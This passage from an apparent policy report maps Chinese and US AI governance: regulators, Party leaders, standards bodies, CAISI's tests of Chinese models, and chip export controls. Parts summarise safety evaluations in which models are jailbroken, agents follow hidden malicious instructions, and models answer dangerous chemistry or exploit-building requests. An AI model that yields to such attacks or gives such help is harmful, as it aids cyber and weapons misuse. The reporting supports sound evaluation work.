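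Zheng Shanjie, who signed the 2023 rule, still ran the NDRC in mid-2026. Xinhua reported that the State Council appointed Yue Xiuhu as another deputy head on June 26, but its notice did not give Yue's responsibilities.

### Science, industry and foreign affairs

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) probably wrote the 2017 national AI plan and certainly led its implementation. It has since moved away from regulation. When the Party revived the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023, the minister, Yin Hejun, became director of its office, and the ministry gave up peripheral tasks such as agricultural technology. It now concentrates on long-term strategy, reform of the research system, and "chokepoint" technologies for which China depends on foreign suppliers. MOST signed the generative AI rule in 2023 but not the companion rule in 2026, which is consistent with a move away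 from regulation, although two rules on different subjects are weak evidence of a trend.

People in China have told Sheehan that MOST is now supposed to be "the OSTP of China", a reference to the White House science office. Sheehan is unsure how close the parallel is. MOST has more direct influence than OSTP in at least one respect, because it helps decide which researchers get funding. It can also advise the top leadership through the commission. A conversation with MOST about where AI is heading might therefore reach influential people, even if the ministry could not promise to regulate anything.

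MIIT promotes AI in industry, does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules and oversees institutes that write standards and test models. MOST led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews of sensitive research, including AI, but Sheehan reports that MIIT took the lead when this became a regulation. Ten departments issued the measures on April 2, 2026, with immediate effect. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says the measures turn abstract ethical principles into procedures that companies can carry out and regulators can check.

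In September 2026 the State Council made Yu Xiaohui a vice minister of MIIT, Xinhua reported. This is apparently the same person who headed CAICT, a ministry research institute that evaluates AI models. If so, the appointment may bring more technical knowledge into MIIT's leadership, and one of the officials closest to Chinese model testing now has the rank to join a government delegation.

The MFA represents China on AI abroad. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI policy within the ministry, and the department's head is titled coordinator for AI affairs. Sheehan expects this department to run any MFA-led delegation and considers it a better choice than the North America department, which led China's delegation in 2024. The arms control department would also have a natural American partner in the State Department's arms control bureau.

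The MFA has little power over AI within China. Asia Society finds that the ministry lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the bodies that manage the industry. It relies heavily on outside experts, particularly at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, whose founding dean, Xue Lan, also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. These experts can help the ministry prepare arguments, but they cannot commit the CAC to any tests or companies to any limits.

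The MFA did not get the new channel either, despite its coordinating title. The Ministry of Commerce announced that the first AI talks of 2026 took place in September within the economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

### The police and the intelligence service

The MPS signed the 2023 rule and the companion rule, and it can investigate crimes. Its Cybersecurity Protection Bureau also runs the graded protection system, which sorts computer networks by importance and sets security duties for each grade. An AI company therefore has to satisfy the police about its networks and the CAC about its models. Asia Society says the ministry is paying more attention to weaknesses in AI systems and the risks of using them, where its work overlaps with the CAC's.

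The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's foreign intelligence service. It did not sign either rule, but the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. Sheehan says the MSS takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. Very little of this is public, and the lack of an MSS signature does not show how much influence it has.

### The Party commissions and the leaders above them

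The ministries turn the Party commissions' decisions into regulations, budgets and plans. The Party also has committees inside the ministries, so its control does not depend on the commissions alone. Four commissions matter most for AI:

- The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission directs the CAC. Xi used to chair it, and Cai Qi chairs it now.
- Ding Xuexiang chairs the Central Science and Technology Commission. It helps to coordinate large state programmes in AI, chips and data infrastructure, and picks out local policy experiments for wider use.
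- The Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission sets economic policy. Xi chairs it, Premier Li Qiang is vice chair and He Lifeng runs its office.
- The Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which was on China's list for the 2024 talks, directs diplomacy.

The names come from Sheehan and Asia Society, who described the following division of work in mid-2026:

| Leader | Position | Main responsibility for AI |
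|---|---|---|
| Cai Qi | Fifth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body; Xi's chief of staff | The CAC, through the cyberspace commission |
| Ding Xuexiang | Sixth-ranking member of the Standing Committee; executive vice premier | Science policy; formally also the NDRC |
| He Lifeng | Politburo member; vice premier | Economic talks with the United States; informal influence in the NDRC |
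| Zhang Guoqing | Politburo member; vice premier | Industry, through MIIT |

Some of these links are matters of public record, such as a vice premier's title or the chair of a commission, while others, including He Lifeng's influence over the NDRC, are analysts' judgements. Ding has formal responsibility for the agency, but He Lifeng helped to run it from 2014 to 2022, first as vice chair and then as chair, and Sheehan describes Zheng Shanjie as He Lifeng's protégé. These connections make his influence likely but don't show how he uses it. Sheehan admits to not knowing what overall effect the NDRC's ties to several leaders have, though on balance they seem useful in a counterpart.

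Cai may matter more to the AI talks than his domestic titles suggest. He also sits on the Central National Security Commission, and Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach the top leadership quickly through him. That is an inference from the organisation chart, but a reasonable one given his daily work for Xi. In June 2026 Cai also became president of the National Academy of Governance, which trains officials. Xinhua's notice of the appointment mentioned no change to his other duties.

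This division complicates matters for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He Lifeng, his counterpart in the trade talks, has close ties to the NDRC but no known formal authority over the CAC, which clears models for public use and answers to Cai. Ding and Cai also outrank him. Any promise He Lifeng made about model testing would therefore need support from other leaders, probably including Xi. Asia Society believes that Xi has kept the AI portfolio divided among senior leaders since the 2022 Party congress. The next congress, due in 2027, will choose a new Politburo and could change who holds each part.

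## Who sets AI standards and tests models in each country?

A technical standard is a published agreement on matters such as what a term means, how to run a test or what result counts as a pass. A regulation is a legal duty that a government can enforce. Companies can usually choose whether to follow a standard, but a regulation can require them to.

In the United States, private organisations write most standards. Committees of engineers from companies, universities and government draft each standard and settle objections. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, accredits their procedures. A 1996 law requires federal agencies to use such standards, where practical, rather than write their own.

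In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, conducts AI research and testing, produces guidelines and standards, and helps put good practice into use, according to its web page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026). Its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, is voluntary. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme to test and compare AI models, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

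In China, state-led committees write the national standards. Some are compulsory and others are only recommended, but a regulator can make a recommended standard binding in practice by using it to decide which companies get clearance. The CAC's March 2025 rule on labelling AI-generated content came with a compulsory standard on how to apply the labels.

The United States and China already meet in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a committee on AI run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each country takes part through its national standards body and has one vote. The American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat. The committee first met in Beijing in 2018, and has since agreed on an AI vocabulary and a standard for how organisations should manage AI. It does not test models, and its standards do not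 bind governments.

### CAISI and its uncertain position

The Commerce Department set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023, under Biden. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though its published evaluations of Chinese models carry the name CAISI.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models. In May 2026 the government announced that leading companies would submit models before release. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, NIST said the tests would focus on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A multi-agency group called TRAINS, which CAISI oversees, was to run them. The administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what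 would happen if a model did badly. CAISI can make recommendations, but it cannot license a model or stop its release.

CAISI also develops tests with companies. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds evaluations, published a chemistry test called DualChem, the first product of a research agreement announced in February 2025. The government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. They usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

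The centre's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April, the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Asia Society attributes this to Burns's earlier work at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over and resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

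In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the June 2 executive order. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to two White House officials, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios. In the *CAISI Letter*, released on June 30 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones.

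CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so the pause may have covered only American models at first, or officials may have made exceptions. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It still had no permanent head. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings, while others think the arrangement might bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

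On June 25 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. In November the Trump administration declined to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents on the voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement reached in September after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A Chinese delegation meeting the centre in December 2026 would find an acting head and a small staff, who might not be free to explain the testing rules.

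### What CAISI found in Chinese models

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out that September. It compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

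The security results were worse for DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets around a model's safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks on a computer, by hiding malicious instructions in the material they handled. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on American frontier models.

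CAISI (2026) used item response theory, a method from school examinations, for its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and σ is a curve that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI weights five subject areas equally.

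CAISI scores models on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 14 times the odds on any given task. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models that were only about two months old.

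The individual scores help explain the disagreement:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (unpublished) | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
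| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly kept up on well-known public tests but fell far behind on the first three. CAISI has a good case for its estimate. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test to make sure it was running the model properly. But PortBench is not public, so Chinese experts cannot check one of the tests on which DeepSeek's model fell furthest behind. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

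The July reports were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model from a Beijing company was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it came out in June. Its overall ability matched that of an American model from December 2025. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

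CAISI worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes gave Kimi K3 and other models access to a simulated company network and measured how far each got through a 32-step attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected targets.

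Some of this work is openly political, which makes CAISI an even more awkward diplomatic partner. Its tasks include looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. In its first DeepSeek report, CAISI counted how often models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed American dominance. In November 2025 CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found that it agreed with about 26% of Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English.

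Chinese officials could reasonably see such tests as part of a political contest. But the three reports from May and July 2026 on Chinese models contain no political tests and deal mostly with capabilities, cyber risks and safeguards. CAISI's technical staff would probably find these reports easier than the 2025 ones to discuss with Chinese experts.

### TC260, CNCERT and CAICT

China divides the equivalent work among several bodies. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes many of the technical documents behind the CAC's rules. One sets out how to test generative AI for bias, privacy violations and politically unacceptable content. An early draft also mentioned long-term risks, including deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 study by the American think tank IAPS. The first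 draft of the national standard that followed left those risks out.

TC260 has since returned to them. It set up a working group on AI safety and security, WG9, which leads the work on many of the new standards. Sheehan expects WG9 to become central to how China understands and handles frontier risks. WG9's experts would probably be more useful in talks on test methods than senior CAC officials, who have the legal power but do not write the procedures.

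CNCERT, the national emergency response centre for computer networks, coordinates cybersecurity work and supports the CAC. It also helped TC260 write China's main catalogue of AI risks.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the industry ministry, MIIT. It evaluates models on a platform called Fangsheng, which covers areas including gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". One of its benchmarks apparently checks whether a model appeals for rights of its own, which relates to worries about humans losing control of AI. CAICT also helps lead an industry alliance, which probably gives it considerable influence over Chinese AI companies. Like CAISI, CAICT tests models, but as far as Asia Society can tell, it has not built the same links with security agencies for classified tests.

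### The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

TC260 and CNCERT published the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and the second on September 15, 2025, under the CAC's guidance. The framework is voluntary. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks.

Version 2.0 sorts risks into three groups:

- Technical risks come from the models, data and systems themselves, such as errors or weak defences against attack.
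- Application risks come from how people use AI, including cyberattacks and help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.
- Derived risks are the wider effects on society and the environment, along with ethical problems and loss of human control.

The second version also introduced grades for AI systems, from low to extremely serious, based on where a system operates, how capable it is and how widely people use it. A simple program that controls a power station could therefore rank higher than a more capable one that writes advertisements. The American order of June 2026 instead selects models by their cyber capabilities.

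The framework gives examples and principles but doesn't set a test score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. New technical standards are meant to supply more detail, and Sheehan describes the framework as the roadmap for them.

### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) grew out of China's wish to join an international network of AI safety institutes. In 2024, as the Biden administration was preparing the network's first meeting, foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts concerned about safety pressed the government to create one. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy then competed to control it. The government settled on an association of existing organisations, which debuted around the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

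The members that Asia Society names are:

- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance
- Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- CAICT
- CCID, another think tank linked to MIIT

The Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao and Tsinghua's Xue Lan backed the association. It is not formally part of the government. Sheehan and others were told that it is under the NDRC, but no public document appears to confirm this. If it is, this may give the association some influence over AI policy, but not the CAC's power to impose tests.

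CnAISDA does not test models itself, but its members do, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and built SALAD-Bench, which checks whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, among other dangers. An American team that wanted to discuss test results would need to talk to people from these members, whoever represented the association. Including the Beijing Academy, another member, would be awkward because the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2025.

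Asia Society hopes the talks will push China to concentrate testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA members with more authority. The talks have little earlier contact to build on, since as of June 2026 American officials, including those from CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even when both attended the same international meetings.

### Which tests could the two sides compare?

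Each government already has material on several of the same subjects:

| Topic | American material | Chinese material | Prospects for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | CAISI's biology questions; DualChem | SALAD-Bench; Framework 2.0 | Good for methods, if the dangerous questions stay secret |
| Jailbreaks and hijacked agents | CAISI's tests with public and custom attacks | OpenCompass tests of resistance to attacks | Good, since many attacks are already public |
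| Cyberattack skills | CAISI's exploit and network tests; classified tests | SALAD-Bench; Framework 2.0 | Limited, since details could help an attacker |
| Loss of human control | Not covered in CAISI's reports on Chinese models | Framework 2.0; part of Fangsheng | Definitions would have to come first |
| Risk terms and levels | NIST's risk framework | Framework 2.0 | Good, with the ISO/IEC vocabulary as a start |
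| Political content | CAISI's counts of Party narratives | The CAC's required content tests | Poor, since the two sides want opposite results |

Some Chinese experts want this kind of exchange. The newsletter aisafetychina collected their views around the May 2026 summit (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and talks about terms and risk frameworks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested sharing methods for evaluating models and for attacking them to find weaknesses, but said China would not accept being drawn into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". China would therefore probably reject an American offer to let it adopt CAISI's tests, but it might accept a comparison that began with both sides' documents.

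The two sides would also have to agree on exactly how to run each test. In July 2026 CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on a benchmark for building exploits, and two weeks later its joint report with the British institute listed the model at 24% on the same benchmark. That gap is harmless in a research paper, but it could matter if two governments had set a threshold between the two scores.

Access to the models is harder to settle. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on its own servers without needing their developers' permission. Chinese testers cannot do this with the strongest American models, because their developers keep the weights private. Chinese researchers have argued that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system, but American officials can easily see this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. The two governments could avoid the problem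 by agreeing on a test that each runs on its own country's models, but then each would have to trust the other's results.

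## Who runs industrial policy and export controls?

Governments use industrial policy to steer what their own economies build, and export controls to limit what foreigners can buy from them. For AI, both mainly concern advanced chips, the data centres that house them, electricity, and certain minerals. The United States controls access to the best chips. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and much military equipment, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Each country can therefore seriously harm the other's technology companies.

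### Who decides what in China

Five Chinese bodies share most of the decisions:

| Body | Chips | Computing centres | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDRC | Plans and approves major projects | Chooses the national hubs | Supervises the National Data Administration |
| MIIT | Sets technical goals and supports manufacturers | Licenses operators and sets capacity targets | Sets security rules for industrial and telecoms data |
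| Ministry of Finance | Holds the largest share of the national chip fund | Supplies budget money | Sets accounting rules for data as an asset |
| State assets regulator (SASAC) | Presses state companies to invest and to buy Chinese chips | Oversees the state telecoms companies that build many of the centres | Little direct role |
| National Data Administration | Little direct role | Helps link the centres into a national network | Writes rules on sharing and selling data |

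China's Ministry of Finance holds about 17% of the third phase of the national chip fund, which began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Large state banks supplied much of the rest of the money. Each year the ministry, the NDRC, MIIT, the customs service and the tax authority together draw up the list of chip companies that qualify for tax breaks.

The main plan for computing centres is Eastern Data, Western Compute. In 2022 the NDRC and three other agencies approved eight regional hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap land and electricity. State telecoms companies then built many of the centres. These companies answer to SASAC, which holds the state's shares in roughly a hundred large companies and grades their managers. SASAC can press companies it oversees to invest in AI even when the returns look poor.

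Provinces and cities add their own subsidies, often for the same industries. In July 2025 Xi publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. An NDRC official can tell a visitor about the national plan with some authority, but not necessarily about everything local governments will build.

### The American programmes

In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for chip factories and $11 billion for research. A company applies, negotiates terms with the department and receives money as it meets construction targets. The Treasury administers a separate tax credit. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of support for Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company, which looks more like Chinese practice than anything in the original programme.

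The Energy Department contributes land, laboratories and supercomputers. It has offered four federal sites for private AI data centres. Under the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, it is combining the national laboratories' computers and scientific data into one platform for AI research. It cannot order utilities to build power plants or states to approve transmission lines.

Pax Silica, the State Department's supply-chain initiative, relies on persuasion. Partner countries sign a non-binding declaration on securing minerals, chips, energy and computing, and Under Secretary Jacob Helberg's office then looks for joint projects. The State Department does not control the chip licences that many partners want most. Singapore was among the first countries to sign, in December 2025, but eleven months later the Commerce Department imposed new licence requirements on advanced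 chips going there.

### Why the NDRC has no American equivalent

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) drafts China's five-year plans, approves large investment projects, guides electricity prices and supervises the national energy and data agencies. It also houses the office that screens foreign investment for security risks. No American body combines these tasks. Congress decides on spending, the White House budget office reviews it, state commissions regulate most electricity prices, and private companies choose where to build. An American delegation would need people from several departments to match the NDRC on data centres alone, and it still could not guarantee that companies would build any.

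It is better to match agencies task by task. For foreign investment, the NDRC's natural counterpart is the Treasury, which chairs the committee that screens such investment in the United States. For AI's energy supply, it is the Energy Department, though the American side would have much less control over the outcome than the NDRC.

### How the United States controls an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for US export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the rules.

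BIS can restrict a type of item by putting it on the Commerce Control List with a code and a reason for control. The code for the most advanced AI chips is 3A090. An exporter looks up the code and the destination to find out whether a sale needs a licence. BIS normally consults the Defense, State and Energy departments before it changes the list, and some entries come from agreements with allies.

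BIS can also restrict a particular buyer through the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that need a licence for goods they could otherwise buy without one. The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury, according to an official rule described in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Any member can propose a name, and the committee has 30 days to vote after the chair, who comes from Commerce, circulates the proposal. Adding a company takes a majority vote, while removing one must be unanimous. An outvoted member can appeal to more senior committees and finally to the president.

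An application for a licence goes through these steps:

1. The exporter tells BIS what the item is, who will receive it and what they will do with it.
2. BIS has nine days to send the application to the Defense, State and Energy departments, which have 30 days to recommend approval, conditions or refusal.
3. If everyone agrees, BIS issues or refuses the licence.
4. If they disagree, a committee chair from Commerce decides. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members, and then to the president.

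Most of the politics happens before any of this, when the government decides how BIS should review a whole class of applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the exporter makes an exceptional case. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips from that presumption to case-by-case review. Trump had agreed to the sales in exchange for a 25% tariff, and the officials who handle individual applications had no say in that agreement.

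### What the Treasury adds

The Treasury's sanctions office can freeze a Chinese company's American assets and bar Americans from dealing with it, which usually also cuts the company off from international banks. A milder list bars Americans from buying shares in companies that the government links to China's military. The Treasury also chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. The committee can impose conditions on a deal, but only the president can block it.

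Since January 2025 the Treasury has also regulated American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI. Investors may not fund a Chinese developer of an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The limit is 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Investments in developers of smaller models may require only a notice to the Treasury. Congress wrote a broader version of these rules into law in December 2025.

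As a result, Bessent has direct authority over sanctions and investment but not over chips. This division of authority became the subject of a public quarrel in the autumn of 2026.

### The chip rules before Shenzhen

Since November 2023, companies have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any firm headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS had to restate this in May 2026, a year after it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide licensing system. But a Chinese company could still rent time on someone else's chips, for example in Malaysia, and train its models there.

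Several officials wanted to close this gap and to put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer suspected of diverting chips to China, on the Entity List. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, reported that Trump approved action in May, in August and on November 5, but that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler delayed it. Lutnick reportedly warned that the controls would start a trade war. The story relies on six unnamed sources, at least some of them clearly Lutnick's opponents. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, reported that Commerce flatly denied that Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued.

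However, Bessent confirmed the main disagreement on the record. On November 13 he told CNBC that the Treasury, the Defense and State departments and the trade representative had for months favoured listing Megaspeed, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

The trade representative has no seat on the committee, but the other three could have outvoted Commerce, since they would have had a majority of the five votes if the Treasury took part. However, the deadline for a vote starts running only when the Commerce chair circulates a proposal, and BIS publishes the rule that gives the decision legal force. No public record shows whether any department formally proposed adding Megaspeed to the list, so Lutnick's opponents may never have forced a vote. By Curi and Caputo's count, Commerce had not added any companies to the list in more than a year.

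Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and Commerce came under intense pressure. On November 16 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a 132-page rule, but the decision was no longer the bureau's own. The BIS (2026) press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom announce that others wrote their rules. Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have wanted to distance himself from this one, or the Treasury may have wanted the credit.

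Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the main terms:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. It does not matter where the data centre is.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small number for a company that trains frontier models. Linked data centres count together.
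- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for buyers that have an American parent company.

The rule exempts some systems run by online retailers and social media companies. BIS skipped the usual public consultation before the rule took effect, as the 2018 act allows, and invited comments afterwards. The important change is for Chinese customers of data centres outside embargoed countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as aimed at data centres inside those countries, but these already faced controls.

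The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to the Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. The scandal probably explains the timing better. Trump had reportedly approved curbs twice before without result, and Commerce acted only after Huang's resignation. Whether the rule was open to negotiation depended heavily on which explanation was right, and a Chinese official could not easily have known that.

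Four days after the Shenzhen meeting, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for all items. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any had taken place. American officials had prepared for Chinese retaliation against the chip rule, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Instead, on November 24, China extended the suspension of some of its own controls. Lutnick's trade war had not begun by the end of the month, but the extension was for only two months, which kept open China's option of restoring the controls.

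### Using export rules on an AI model

Commerce had already stretched its export powers in June, when it restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without changing any published list. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the June 12 letter, signed by Lutnick, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to the models. Export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export.

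Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably screen users by nationality, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*.

The government gave two rather different reasons. Lutnick warned in the letter that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters account relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling weaknesses in Fable 5. The first is a normal reason for export controls, while the second sounds more like a safety regulator's complaint about a product.

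The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls this odd and adds that the letter did not identify the military uses. Anthropic might also have argued that an exception for widely available software applied. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Diffusion Rule had created an export category for AI model weights, but the government was not enforcing that rule and formally removed the category in November.

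Commerce first allowed selected companies to use the models again in late June. On June 30, 18 days after the first letter (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls so soon that courts had little chance to consider the legal doubts, and it could try the same method on another company.

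### How China controls an export

China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, and a detailed regulation on dual-use goods followed in December 2024. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs the dual-use system. It draws up the control list with other departments, and it can impose temporary controls on unlisted goods for up to two years with the State Council's approval. It also needs the State Council's approval to ban exports to a particular country or organisation, and in some cases it needs approval from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, as well.

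An exporter of a controlled item applies for a licence and must say who will use the item and for what. MOFCOM reviews the application alone or with other departments and normally has 45 working days to decide, though expert reviews and inspections can extend this. Customs officers then check the licence at the border. The formal steps resemble the American ones, but China has no published rule for how departments vote and no public sequence of appeals, so outsiders cannot tell who objected to a decision or who settled it.

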